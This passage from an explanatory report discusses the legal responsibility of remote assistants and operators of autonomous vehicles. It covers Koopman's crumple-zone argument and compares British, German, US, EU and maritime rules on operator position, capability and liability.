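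7. The company changes the job title to "remote assistant".

The person in step 1 is clearly responsible for the crash. Koopman finds no later step at which someone who presses "go" at a red light stops being responsible, and points out that nothing technical changes in step 7.

The argument is convincing about responsibility for the answer itself. But the person stops watching in step 6, and so no longer has a duty to catch errors that the software does not report. They have only a narrower duty to answer carefully, which is also how Koopman describes the role elsewhere. The companies would object to step 6 for a different reason. Koopman assumes that the trolley is all but certain to move once someone presses "go", but the companies say that a real car checks the answer and can refuse it.

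Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a Waymo that went through a red light in January 2024 after an incorrect command from a remote worker. A moped rider who had a green light fell, apparently in reaction, and nobody reported an injury. The school bus case in Austin is a second example. These two cases disprove the claim that the cars always reject dangerous advice, but they are too few to give a failure rate. A company could measure that rate by feeding wrong answers to its software in simulation, then publish the share that the software acts on.

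The dispute affects how a victim can get compensation. If an employee made the mistake, the victim can sue for negligence, and the employer is normally liable. If only the product failed, the victim has to show that it was defective, which takes expensive experts. American courts also hear claims that a company was negligent in its designs or training, so Koopman goes too far in saying that companies are immune from negligence claims in such cases. But proving that somebody called a red light green is much easier than proving a defect in a neural network. Gallun, whom the journalist Junko Yoshida interviewed in *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question*, says that once a statute names the remote driver as the operator, courts can apply the ordinary rules for drivers and their employers.

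Job titles also matter in Britain. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Remote driving*, a remote "driver" faces much greater criminal liability after an accident than a "remote assistant". That gives companies and their staff a reason to prefer the second title, whatever the work involves.

Koopman does not want assistants to carry the blame personally, because that would make them a moral crumple zone. Koopman would instead hold the maker of the driving system responsible for negligent driving whenever the system is engaged, even if a person gave it bad advice. Assistants could still have a duty of care, as long as it serves mainly to make their employer pay. Koopman also wants remote staff to work where the courts have jurisdiction over them and to hold a license for the vehicles they help. About half of Waymo's remote staff are overseas and need only a local driver's license,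 according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

### How laws place the operator and the liability

Laws can specify where an operator must be, what the operator must be able to do, or who is responsible for harm. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers all three for some vehicles. Germany's ordinance on remote driving took effect on December 1, 2025 for a five-year trial period, according to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The other texts in the table mostly cover one or two of the three matters.

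| Law or proposal | Where the person must be | What the person must be able to do | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, car with a "user-in-charge" | In the car, in position to control it | Take over when the car demands it | Not the user, until the time to take over runs out |
| Same act, car without one | Not fixed | Detect and respond to problems | A licensed company has general responsibility |
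| Law Commission advice on remote driving | Not abroad, for now | Drive safely by screen | The company, for what the driver could not know or control |
| German ordinance | In a control room | Steer the vehicle using cameras and sensors | The vehicle's keeper, under general traffic law |
| California | Technicians nearby, from July 2028 | Answer emergency crews within 30 seconds | Police can send the company a notice of noncompliance |
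| Texas | Not fixed | Nothing, if the car can stop safely by itself | The owner of the driving system, for traffic offenses |
| EU Machinery Regulation | At a distance | See the work area, and stop, start or move the machine to safety | Left to other laws |
| EU AI Act | Not fixed | Understand, override and stop the system | Left to other laws |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) code for autonomous ships | Aboard or ashore | Intervene when necessary | One human master |

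The British rules for a user-in-charge, a person who sits in a car that is driving itself and could take control, come closest to meeting the three conditions. The car may issue a "transition demand" for the user to take over, which anyone entitled to sit there must be able to perceive, including people with disabilities. The user must have enough time to prepare and take over, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. Until that time runs out, the user commits no offense through the way the car drives. The user stays protected if the car hands over when even a careful and competent driver could not avoid breaking the law. A user who moves to the back seat still has the same legal duties.

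The act does not fix the length of the transition. The Department for Transport notes that a UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least 10 seconds, after which the car must begin to stop by itself. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took 25.7 seconds to take over. With a 10-second transition, that driver would be liable for the last 15.7 seconds, or about 490 meters at 70 mph. The car must also cope safely with a user who does not respond, which makes the rule less harsh. If the car fails to do so, the user is protected again.

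British drivers cannot yet rely on any of this. The government has brought into force the act's permit scheme for passenger services, but much of the rest still needs detailed regulations, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Full implementation should come in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. From January 7, 2027, companies may not market a car in Britain as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has approved it as such. This should help with the first condition, since a driver misled by advertising may not know that their job is to watch.

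Under the act, a vehicle does not travel "autonomously" if anyone is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A robotaxi with a stop-button monitor would therefore not count as self-driving in Britain, and neither would one of three cars watched by a Chinese-style remote safety officer. The Law Commission likewise concludes that someone who watches from a distance and can only apply an emergency brake is driving. This agrees with Koopman's view of step 4 of the trolley example. The proposed defense is needed, however, because it would be unfair to hold such a person to everything expected of a driver with a full set of controls.

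The act is less clear about step 6. The Department for Transport says that remote assistance "should not be safety critical" and that the driving system should keep final responsibility. Taken strictly, that would stop a car from asking an assistant whether a school bus is loading children, because a wrong answer could kill someone. Either the car must answer such questions itself, or the government must admit that some assistants do safety-critical work.

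In Britain, the Law Commission recommended banning remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight unless a safety driver is in the car or the company has obtained a special order by proving its safety case. It also recommended that anyone hurt by a remotely driven car receive compensation without having to prove fault. The commission's page still lists the advice as awaiting a government decision. Germany permits trials under national rules on approvals, equipment and responsibilities. A driver at a control-room desk satisfies the German rule on position, but can fairly be held responsible only if the picture and the connection are good enough, which is why the equipment rules matter.

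Texas requires autonomous cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition unaided, and since 2017 it has treated the owner of the driving system as the car's operator for traffic offenses. No employee has to be at the scene, so none can become a crumple zone there. According to Koopman, Oklahoma goes further and makes the driving computer itself responsible for traffic violations, which he calls laughable because a computer cannot be held to account. California's new rules deal mostly with what happens after a car gets into trouble. They give firefighters somebody to call, but that person may have no way to prevent the next collision.

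The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, covers autonomous mobile machines such as driverless warehouse trucks, but not ordinary road vehicles. It provides for a "supervisor", in a narrower sense than usual. The machine must alert this person to danger, so they don't have to watch all the time. They may give commands only while they can see the area where the machine is moving, directly or through a camera. This arrangement meets the first two conditions well if the machine detects the danger, but fails both if it doesn't.

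Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, resist trusting them too much, and stop them safely. For some systems that identify people by face or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The requirement on overtrust is hard to meet with a training course, because overtrust grows the longer a system runs without incident. The article does not apply directly to cars, aircraft, trains or ships, which have their own safety laws.

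The IMO's committees agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. The IMO plans to start with a voluntary code and make it mandatory in 2032. Keeping a single master makes it clear whom to ask after an accident. But if the link to the ship fails, a master ashore may still be responsible for it and can neither see what the ship is doing nor control it. Blame for what the ship does during that time belongs with whoever decided that it could sail without a crew.

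All these rules depend on someone being able to reconstruct what the operator could see and do. In Britain, people who claim the user-in-charge's immunity have to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. The evidence is in the car's data, which the company will usually hold. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the government to make companies share such information. Its examples of who might receive it are public authorities, manufacturers and insurers, but not the accused driver.
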